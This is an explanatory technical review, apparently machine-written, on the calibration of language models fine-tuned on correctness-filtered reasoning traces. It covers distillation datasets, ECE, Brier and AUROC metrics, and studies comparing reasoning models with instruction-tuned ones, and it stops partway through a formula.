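# Calibration of language models fine-tuned on filtered reasoning traces

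## How models are trained on filtered reasoning traces and how their confidence is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Developers make many of these models by collecting traces for questions with known answers, discarding the traces that end in a wrong answer, and training a model to imitate the rest. The model learns only from traces that reached the right answer, but it will still get some users' questions wrong, and users need some way to tell when to distrust it. They can use the model's confidence, measured from its internal probabilities, from a number it states, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked again. The question is whether confidence is calibrated after this training, meaning that answers at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and whether it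 is still lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

### The training recipe

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Since the draws are random, one question can produce many different traces, some with right answers and some with wrong ones. The recipe makes use of that spread:

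1. Sample *k* traces for each training question.
2. Compare each final answer with a reference answer. For a maths problem a program can do this, and for a coding problem the program runs the submitted code on test cases.
3. Discard the traces that fail.
4. Thin out the rest, by removing near-duplicates or by capping the number of traces per question.
5. Fine-tune a model on the traces that remain.

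The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability a model gives to chosen target texts. Write *x* for the question, *r* for the trace, *y* for the final answer and *D* for the set of filtered traces, and let $w_1, \dots, w_T$ be the tokens of *r* followed by *y*. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,r,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\left(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}\right)$$

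where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the kept trace. The inner sum is the log-probability of the whole trace and answer, which is how *Generative Reward Models* (2024) states the same loss, apart from a stray minus sign. The loss reaches zero only if every token of every kept trace gets probability 1.

This formula does not include discarded traces. If a model solves one question in 90 of 100 tries and another in 5 of 100, and the cap is four traces per question, each question contributes four correct traces to *D*. The loss treats the two alike, which is one reason some researchers expect this training to make models overconfident.

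Thinning out the correct traces can remove more traces than the correctness check does. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and then drew 100 traces per question from each model. They dropped traces with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, then kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-parameter model produced an average of 53.3 correct traces per question, of which only 5.25 were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct traces but only 2.78 distinct ones, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the training questions. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) instead describes sampling 32 solutions per maths problem and 64 per coding problem, then capping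 the number kept for each problem so that easy problems would not be overrepresented.

### Traces from the model itself and traces from a teacher

In early versions of this method, a model learned from its own traces. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter pretrained base model, with a few worked examples and collected one trace per question. A pretrained base model has learned only to continue text and has not been instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. They kept the traces with right answers, fine-tuned on them and repeated the process, starting each round of fine-tuning from the original model. The final model reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about 30 times larger.

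Two features of *STaR* bear on confidence. First, its filter assumes that traces with right answers are better traces, as Zelikman and colleagues openly state. This assumption is weaker on questions with five options, where a blind guess passes one time in five, than on problems whose answer is a long number. Second, the filter leaves no training examples from questions the model fails, so they added a step called rationalization. They showed the model the right answer as a hint, collected a trace that reached it, and left the hint out of the training example. The example therefore shows the model solving a question it could not solve unaided.

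Zelikman and colleagues also connect the filter to reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the gradient of the expected reward *J* is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\ \nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the sampled trace and answer. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is zero for a wrong answer, so wrong traces drop out, just as they do in the filter.

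The one-round version with many samples per question is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a name introduced by Yuan and colleagues. When they fine-tuned the pretrained LLaMA-7B on human solutions alone, it scored 35.9% on GSM8K. Adding the model's own filtered traces raised the score to 41.7%, and pooling traces from several models raised it to 49.3%. All three training sets included the human solutions, so these results don't show the effect of training on filtered traces alone.

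Pooling was a step towards distillation, now the most important form, in which a student model learns from traces that a stronger teacher wrote. The best-known case is the family of students that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on traces from its R1 model line. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company put a model through a first stage of reinforcement learning, sampled several responses per prompt from the resulting checkpoint, and kept only the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which the company added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The exact total is 804,745, of which 395,285 are maths and 211,129 are code. The maths examples average about 6,100 tokens.

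DeepSeek trained six smaller students on this set, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also trained R1 itself on the set, starting again from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, and followed this with a second stage of reinforcement learning. Unlike the students, R1 therefore also learned from wrong answers. The reinforcement learning algorithm samples a group of answers to one question and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then lowers the probability of the wrong traces, which SFT on filtered traces never does directly.

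### How strict the filters are

The phrase "filtered traces" covers datasets with very different shares of wrong answers. The standard for correctness varies even within the R1 distillation set. A fixed rule decides correctness for part of the reasoning data. For the rest, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that another model, DeepSeek-V3, judges each answer by comparing it with the reference. The developers also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code to keep the data readable. The other 200,000 examples, which include the factual questions, came through a separate pipeline in which human annotators checked outputs. A model distilled from R1 has therefore had most of its filtered training on maths and code, and little on questions of fact.

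DeepSeek did not release its traces, so several groups made their own with R1 as the teacher. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) gives the most exact account of a filter. The company, which pools computing power from volunteers, sampled two million responses and kept about 900,000 for fine-tuning. Maths answers had to be right. Solutions to algorithmic coding problems had to pass 90% of their tests, which lets through some programs with bugs. For open-ended science questions, a judge model had to give the response at least 90 points out of 100 for agreement with the most upvoted answer on the source forum, a looser standard of correctness than the one for maths. The company also capped responses at 12,000 tokens and found that most responses that hit the cap were wrong. It published the discarded traces too, so anyone can train on both kinds and compare the results. *SYNTHETIC-2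 Release* (2025) announced a successor dataset of four million verified traces.

Other teams used similar filters. A survey of the replications, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that Bespoke-Stratos-17k excludes traces with incorrect solutions. Hugging Face's *Open R1* project generated two answers to each of 400,000 maths problems and kept 220,000 problems with correct traces.

The s1K dataset, which has 1,000 hard questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, is an example of loose filtering. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately allowed wrong traces in *s1* because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning more than correct solutions. Their language-model grader judged 53.6% of the traces in s1K correct, and 63.0% of those in the follow-up set, s1K-1.1. They filtered the questions by difficulty, removing any that either of two Qwen2.5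 instruction-tuned models could already solve.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's move from verified to unfiltered answers. The first large release had verified maths and code, the second mixed verified and unverified traces, and the third had 16 answers per question and no filter on answers.

| Dataset | Size | Check on correctness | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
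| R1 distillation set | about 800,000 | Only correct traces in the reasoning part (about 600,000) | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 17,000 | Only correct traces | *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | Answer matching for maths, unit tests for code | Guha and colleagues |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 problems | Only problems with correct traces | Hugging Face |
| SYNTHETIC-1, fine-tuning subset | about 900,000 | Right answer in maths; 90% threshold for code tests and judge scores | Prime Intellect |
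| OpenThoughts2-1M | about 1 million | About 600,000 verified, 200,000 unverified from new sources | Guha and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 1.2 million | None | Guha and colleagues |
| s1K | 1,000 | None; 53.6% correct | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | None; 63.0% correct | Muennighoff and colleagues |

Guha and colleagues dropped the filter after testing it. They generated 63,200 answers, applied one filter at a time, drew 31,600 of the surviving examples and fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. With maths data, the average benchmark score was 41.6 for a random selection and 40.0 for a GPT-verified one. On maths benchmarks alone, the scores were 64.8 and 61.4. Checking answers therefore did not improve accuracy at this scale. The experiment did not measure the filter's effect on confidence. It does show that the label "distilled reasoning model" is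 a poor guide to whether a model was trained on wrong answers.

### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24. The model writes a short trace (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408) and correctly answers 408. There are three common ways to measure the model's confidence in that answer. The figures below are invented to show how the three measures can differ.

**Token-level confidence** comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If the answer consists of the tokens "40" and "8", with probabilities 0.95 and 0.98, the confidence is their product, 0.93. This is harder to interpret for reasoning models, because they write the answer after the trace. If the trace contained the error 17 × 4 = 58, the sum would be 398 instead of 408, and the model would probably copy "398" into its answer with a probability close to 1. The confidence would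 then mostly measure how strongly the trace supports the answer. Some researchers instead average the token probabilities over the whole trace. Others ask the model whether the proposed answer is true and use the probability of the token "True", a method known as P(True).

**Verbalized confidence** is the confidence a model states in its output, as a number or a phrase, such as "408, confidence 90%". Measuring it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but the result depends on how the request is worded. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which compares instruction-tuned models with models distilled from R1, tested three wordings. The first asked for reasoning, an answer and a confidence together, the second asked for the confidence as a probability between 0 and 1, and the third asked for the confidence in a second round, after the model had answered.

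It also matters when the model is asked for its confidence, because a number stated before the trace and one stated after it estimate different things (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026, *CALIBER*). Before reasoning, the model can estimate only the chance that it will solve the question, $P(\text{correct} \mid x)$. Afterwards, it can estimate the chance that this particular answer is right, $P(\text{correct} \mid x, r, y)$. A model that gets 17 × 24 right in seven tries out of ten would be calibrated if it stated 70% beforehand. After a trace with a visible error, it should state a probability near zero. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, analyse the process more finely, in three stages.

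**Agreement confidence** is the share of sampled traces that end in the most common answer. If the model answers the question ten times and seven traces end in 408, two in 398 and one in 418, the agreement confidence of 408 is 0.7. The calculation doesn't use a reference answer, so if seven traces had made the same mistake and ended in 398, that answer would also have had an agreement confidence of 0.7.

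So the same model can have three valid confidences on the same question, here 0.93, 0.90 and 0.70. Training could raise one without changing another, so a claim that a model "became overconfident" is incomplete unless it specifies which confidence changed.

### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Whatever its source, a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 for answer *i* can be set against the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that among all answers with confidence *p*, a share *p* is right:

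$$P(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

Three scores are in common use. Take a model that gives ten answers, five at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.6:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *n* answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

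$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into separate bins, and ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. A lower ECE means better calibration. The model is overconfident in both bins, and overall its average confidence is 0.75 while its accuracy is 0.6.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

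$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

The four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The sum is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225. A lower score is again better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks at their order. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

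$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\left[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\right]$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the right and wrong answers. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them (0.9 against 0.6), the two are equal in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the same quantity as a measure of error detection. Every answer below a confidence threshold is flagged, and the score measures how well the flags separate errors from right answers over all possible thresholds.

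A second model might give the same ten answers, six of them right, and assign each a confidence of 0.6. All ten fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is exactly 0. But every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5, and the confidence scores don't help a user identify the four wrong answers. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses the constant predictor as its example of a classifier that is perfectly calibrated without being accurate, and Finlay and colleagues warn for the same reason that ECE can mislead when read alone.

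The second model's Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's 0.225, although its ECE is much better. The rankings differ because the Brier score, unlike ECE, is proper, meaning that a forecaster does best by stating the probability for each answer as exactly as possible. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected Brier score of stating *c* is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$. Its derivative with respect to *c* is $2(c - p)$, so the minimum is at *c* = *p*. ECE is a perfect 0 both for the constant 0.6 and for an ideal forecaster who puts 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one.

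A model can also have a high AUROC and a poor ECE. Suppose a third model assigns 0.99 confidence to the six right answers and 0.95 to the four wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.37, because all ten answers land in the top bin with an average confidence of 0.974 and an accuracy of 0.6. This fault is easier to repair than the second model's. A developer with some labelled questions can fit a rule that lowers high confidences without changing their order. Temperature scaling, the best-known rule of this type, divides the model's raw score by a constant before turning it into a probability. Such a rule can lower ECE but can't improve AUROC, so a fall in AUROC after training would be more serious than a rise in ECE.

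Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the number of bins, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. If the model in the table had got four of its five answers at 0.6 right, it would be overconfident by 0.1 in one bin and underconfident by 0.2 in the other, for an ECE of 0.15. With a single bin, the errors would partly cancel and ECE would drop to 0.05. Zeng and colleagues therefore report both ECE with ten bins and a variant whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. On factual tests, they compute both scores only from the questions a model attempted, so a model that declines questions it would have got wrong is scored on an easier set than a model that answers everything.

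### When ECE falls because accuracy rose

Training on reasoning traces usually aims to raise accuracy, and higher accuracy can lower ECE even if confidence doesn't change. For example, a model that gives 90% confidence on every answer but gets only 30% right has an ECE of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If training raises its accuracy to 70% and its confidence stays at 90%, ECE falls by two thirds, to 0.2. AUROC is 0.5 both before and after training because right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

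Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out the general case. If every answer has confidence *q* and accuracy is *a*, then

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

For an overconfident model, ECE is *q* − *a*, so it falls one for one as accuracy rises. The Brier score, although it is a proper score, also falls as accuracy rises whenever *q* is above 0.5. In the example, it falls from 0.57 to 0.25. The paper compared pairs of models on several benchmarks, 40 data points in all, and found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. It lists the study by Zeng and colleagues among those that compare raw scores across models.

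Yang and colleagues propose three corrections. The first compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, so their accuracy is equal. The second reweights the answers of the more accurate model. If its accuracy is $a_A$ and the other's is $a_B$, each right answer gets weight $a_B/a_A$ and each wrong one $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$. In the example, right answers after training get weight 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and wrong ones 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The weighted accuracy is 0.3 and ECE returns to 0.6, which erases the improvement. The third correction has both models judge a common pool of candidate answers. With these controls, many apparent advantages shrank, and the model with the better raw score often became the worse one.

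Those experiments compare small models with large ones, and models with reasoning switched on against the same models with it switched off. None compares a model before and after fine-tuning on filtered traces, so the effect may be larger or smaller in that case. The corrections can also bias a before-and-after comparison. The first leaves out every question that the student solves and the starting model fails, which is where training made a difference. The second assumes that the model's confidence on right answers and on wrong answers would stay the same if it were less accurate.

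If a model reports 90% confidence in every answer, that figure is closer to the truth when 70% of its answers are right than when 30% are. The fall in ECE therefore reflects a benefit to users, but it is only weak evidence that the model has become better at judging its own answers, which is the conclusion people usually draw. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers, so it avoids this direct effect of accuracy. It can still shift as accuracy improves, because the model no longer makes its easy mistakes and the remaining errors may be harder to tell from right answers.

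### Three models to compare with

To judge whether training improved or damaged a model's calibration, researchers compare it with the pretrained base model, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, or the teacher. The conclusion can depend on this choice, because the trained model may have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than one of these and a higher ECE than another. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, its ECE is the absolute difference between that confidence and its accuracy.

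| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Student | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The student has half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the instruction-tuned model and five times that of the other two. Papers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same figures, depending on which model they compare the student with. Reweighting the student's results to match the instruction-tuned model's accuracy of 0.45 raises the student's ECE to 0.45 and shrinks its lead over that model from 0.25 to 0.05.

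Comparing a student with its starting model isolates the effect of the fine-tuning, but papers do not always use the starting model as the baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the starting model of each of its six students. Only the largest, built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, started from an instruction-tuned model; the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, for example, started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. Zeng and colleagues compare the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of the same size, which derive from the same pretrained models but were not the students' starting points. A difference between them could therefore come from the traces or from the instruction tuning that only the Qwen2.5 baselines received. The students in *s1* and *OpenThoughts* did start from instruction-tuned models, so comparing them with those models does isolate the effect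 of the fine-tuning.

The pretrained base model is the cleaner reference for most R1 students, but it is awkward to use for verbalized confidence. It has not been trained to answer requests for its confidence, so a number it gives may mean little. Studies of verbalized confidence will therefore tend to use an instruction-tuned model as the reference. Token-level and agreement confidence are easier to compare between the base model and the student.

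Comparing the student with its teacher tests whether the student inherits the teacher's confidence along with its method. Their accuracy often differs widely, so the distortion of ECE is often large too. With R1, there is also a mismatch between the checkpoint that wrote the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, which was taken after the first stage of reinforcement learning, and the R1 that researchers can test, which went through another round of fine-tuning and a second reinforcement learning stage. When a student of R1 is worse calibrated than R1, part of the difference may come from this later training.

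## The view that training on reasoning traces improves calibration

People who expect this training to improve calibration can cite an experiment and a theoretical argument. In the experiment, the verbalized confidence of models that write long reasoning traces was closer to their real accuracy than that of instruction-tuned models. The theoretical argument is about token probabilities. SFT minimizes a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, while reinforcement learning maximizes a reward that can favour certainty. The experimental result could hold without the theoretical argument, or the reverse, and some of the models in the experiment had gone through reinforcement learning.

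### Six reasoning models on six datasets

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same families. They paired R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, QwQ and OR1-Preview with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct; GLM-Z1 with GLM-4; and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. They compared the sixth model, Qwen3-32B, with itself, because the prompt can turn its reasoning on or off.

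Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions, on which reasoning adds little accuracy. The other four are the maths and non-maths parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two hard multiple-choice tests. Each dataset contributed 1,000 questions. Every model got the same prompt, with instructions to reason to an answer, assess its confidence by reviewing that reasoning, and pick one of ten confidence classes. The classes run from "Almost no chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), and an answer in the top class counts as 95% confidence.

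Yoon and colleagues tested six models on six datasets and report that the reasoning model was strictly better calibrated than its counterpart in 33 of the 36 settings. The three exceptions, all in AUROC, are GLM-Z1 on both maths sets and EXAONE-Deep on the non-maths part of SuperGPQA. Their full results contain a fourth exception, because the R1 student has a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on MMLU-Pro maths. The count is therefore 32 of 36 across ECE, Brier score and AUROC. QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode also have identical scores in the main results, to the third decimal on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error. If one of the two is dropped, the reasoning model is still better calibrated in 26 of 30 settings.

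The R1 student is the most relevant of the six because DeepSeek trained it by SFT on the R1 distillation set, with no reinforcement learning. In each cell below, the student's score comes first and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's second.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.727 / 0.718 | 0.042 / 0.129 | 0.157 / 0.176 | 0.782 / 0.769 |
| NonambigQA | 0.491 / 0.517 | 0.195 / 0.297 | 0.241 / 0.303 | 0.749 / 0.720 |
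| SuperGPQA, maths | 0.592 / 0.485 | 0.115 / 0.230 | 0.218 / 0.295 | 0.677 / 0.621 |
| SuperGPQA, non-maths | 0.401 / 0.333 | 0.245 / 0.431 | 0.305 / 0.416 | 0.537 / 0.522 |
| MMLU-Pro, maths | 0.785 / 0.669 | 0.105 / 0.094 | 0.121 / 0.170 | 0.842 / 0.806 |
| MMLU-Pro, non-maths | 0.646 / 0.560 | 0.039 / 0.230 | 0.213 / 0.283 | 0.654 / 0.636 |

The comparison is clearest on the factual datasets, where higher accuracy can't explain the student's lower ECE. On TriviaQA, the student's ECE is a third of the instruction-tuned model's, although their accuracy differs by less than one point. On NonambigQA, the student has the lower ECE despite being less accurate. Higher accuracy could explain most of the calibration gain on SuperGPQA maths, where accuracy rose by 0.107 and ECE fell by 0.115.

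The two models also use the scale differently. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two classes, while getting 72% of them right. The student spread its answers over more classes, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy. But its confidence rarely fell below 55%, which helps explain its higher ECE on NonambigQA, where it got fewer than half the questions right.

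The evidence that the student's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones is weaker. Its AUROC on TriviaQA is only 0.013 higher than the instruction-tuned model's. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison on five resampled sets of questions, the average difference was 0.015, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for each model. The difference in ECE, 0.051 against 0.100, was about three times the corresponding standard deviation. When they sampled the student's tokens randomly at its recommended temperature, instead of always taking the most probable one, its ECE stayed well below the instruction-tuned model's. But its AUROC fell slightly below that model's, to 0.767 against 0.769 on TriviaQA and 0.716 against 0.720 on NonambigQA.

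Yoon and colleagues attribute this slip to the student's wider range of confidences, which they think lowers AUROC. That explanation is doubtful. AUROC counts ties as half, so splitting a group of tied answers into finer confidence levels lowers it only if the wrong answers in the group tend to get the higher levels. If the extra levels helped separate right answers from wrong ones, AUROC would rise.

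The results also depend on how the request for confidence is worded. When the models gave a plain number such as 0.95 instead of choosing a class, the student's advantage in ECE nearly vanished on TriviaQA (0.184 against 0.195) and reversed on NonambigQA (0.380 against 0.374). Its advantage in AUROC grew, to 0.806 against 0.735 on TriviaQA and 0.770 against 0.672 on NonambigQA. A developer can correct poor ECE after training but not poor AUROC, so the plain-number test is in one respect better evidence for the optimistic view than the main result. However, a user who relied on the uncorrected numbers would be misled about as badly by either model.

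### What the trace contributes

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to "slow thinking", meaning exploring alternatives, checking and backtracking. To test this, they cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each cut. They used the two factual datasets, where accuracy changes little across the cuts.

In one example, the question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The R1 student answered correctly, with Cleisthenes, wherever the trace was cut off. Its confidence rose after the part of the trace saying that he had created the council, fell when the trace turned to Pericles, and rose again once Pericles was ruled out. Across questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the trace in nearly every test. The slope of a line fitted to ECE on TriviaQA was −0.007 for the student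 and +0.004 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no significant trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any trace. Lengthening a finished trace by adding "Wait," to the end, which makes the model continue, did not consistently improve calibration.

They then removed parts of the student's traces and asked the student again for an answer and a confidence. GPT-4.1 rewrote the traces for two of the conditions, deleting hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" in one and keeping only the steps that directly supported the final answer in the other. The last row of the table gives Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's scores for comparison.

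| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Student, no reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Student, no hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Student, no exploration or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| Student, no trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |
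| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.297 | 0.720 |

Removing exploration and backtracking almost quadrupled ECE on TriviaQA, although accuracy barely changed (0.727 before, 0.731 after). Some of this increase may come from missing hedges, because pruning a trace usually deletes those too. In Yoon and colleagues' example about the Danish Order of the Elephant, the pruned version contains no expression of doubt. Deleting hedges alone made the student more confident overall but raised its AUROC to 0.837, while pruning the exploration lowered it to 0.734. Hedges seem to affect mainly how high the stated confidence is, while the exploration of alternatives seems to carry information about which answers are wrong.

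A trace that contains only support for one answer is also a biased summary of the evidence, and a human reader would probably be overconfident after reading it too. The experiment shows that the student's stated confidence depends on what its trace contains, but not that fine-tuning taught the student to judge its own answers.

The table suggests otherwise. Without a trace, the student has a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than the instruction-tuned model on both datasets. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) examines whether a model can state its uncertainty directly or must first generate tokens that explore possible answers. This exploration appears to be necessary for the student.

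Yoon and colleagues also put three of the R1 student's traces into the prompts of non-reasoning models as examples, without changing anything else about the models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.135 to 0.091. GLM-4's fell from 0.150 to 0.029, matching that of GLM-Z1, its trained reasoning counterpart. In their published abstract, they describe this result as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains". If so, training on traces improves calibration because it gets the model to write such traces unprompted, and a developer can get part or all of the benefit from a prompt.

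### Whether fine-tuning deserves the credit

The student's full-trace scores depend partly on text added to its traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely reasoned about their confidence even though the prompt asked for it. Only four of 100 sampled traces from the student did so explicitly. Yoon and colleagues therefore added a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process" to these models' traces and let them continue. The row for "no reasoning about confidence" gives the results without this addition. There, the student keeps most of its lead over the instruction-tuned model in ECE, which is still far lower on both datasets, but loses its small lead in AUROC, scoring 0.763 against 0.769 and 0.718 against 0.720.

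The non-reasoning models still had higher ECE when given extra help. Yoon and colleagues gave them a separate turn for assessing confidence, had them propose four candidate answers, or had them rate their confidence after each of four steps. The best of these methods reduced Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's ECE on TriviaQA to 0.107, which was still more than twice the student's.

A second difficulty is that the 33 settings mix several kinds of training. QwQ's announcement is subtitled "Embracing the power of reinforcement learning", and Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) report in *Know When You're Wrong* that the Qwen3 models finish their training with reinforcement learning. Only the R1 student's six settings clearly bear on SFT with filtered traces, and the student was better on all three scores in five of them. QwQ did about as well as the student on TriviaQA, with a higher ECE (0.063) but also a higher AUROC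 (0.807). QwQ therefore stated well-calibrated confidence in words despite its reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to combine these results with the argument that SFT is the safer method.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is also an imperfect baseline because the student did not start from it. If instruction tuning made that model overconfident, the student could look better calibrated only because it skipped that stage. The Qwen3 comparison avoids this problem because the same weights produce both sets of answers. Its main scores may be copies of QwQ's, but in a separate test, where the models chose a phrase with no number attached, thinking mode had an ECE of 0.079 on TriviaQA, against 0.169 without thinking. This is good evidence that writing a trace improves calibration, but it doesn't show the effect of training, because the study includes no pretrained model to compare against.

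The advantage may also depend on model size. Yoon and colleagues found that it was greater in larger models, while Zeng and colleagues found that small reasoning models had become worse at recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

### The likelihood argument

The theoretical case starts from the cross-entropy loss used in SFT. Suppose that outputs *y* follow a question *x* with frequencies $P(y \mid x)$ in the training distribution, and that the model gives them probabilities $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The expected loss splits into two parts:

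$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ depends only on the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's, and is zero only when the two are equal. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper score, like the Brier score. Xie and colleagues conclude from this that SFT promotes calibration when the training data represent the task.

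A reward for correct answers has no such property. Suppose that a model must judge whether its own answer is right, that the answer has a 60% chance of being right, and that a correct judgement earns a reward of 1. If the model says "Yes" with probability *s*, its expected reward is

$$0.6s + 0.4(1-s) = 0.4 + 0.2s$$

which is highest at *s* = 1. Under cross-entropy, the expected loss is $-0.6\log s - 0.4\log(1-s)$, and the minimum is at *s* = 0.6. Reward maximization thus favours a model that always says "Yes" here, even though it will be wrong 40% of the time.

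No real model reaches the minimum of its loss, so the simple version of the argument proves less than it seems to. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, need a weaker assumption. They measure agreement confidence, counting responses with the same meaning as one answer. Write $c_x$ for that confidence on question *x*. They then consider simple adjustments to the model, of the form

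$$\tilde\pi(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\exp\big(\tau(c_x)\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ gives the most common answer}]\big)$$

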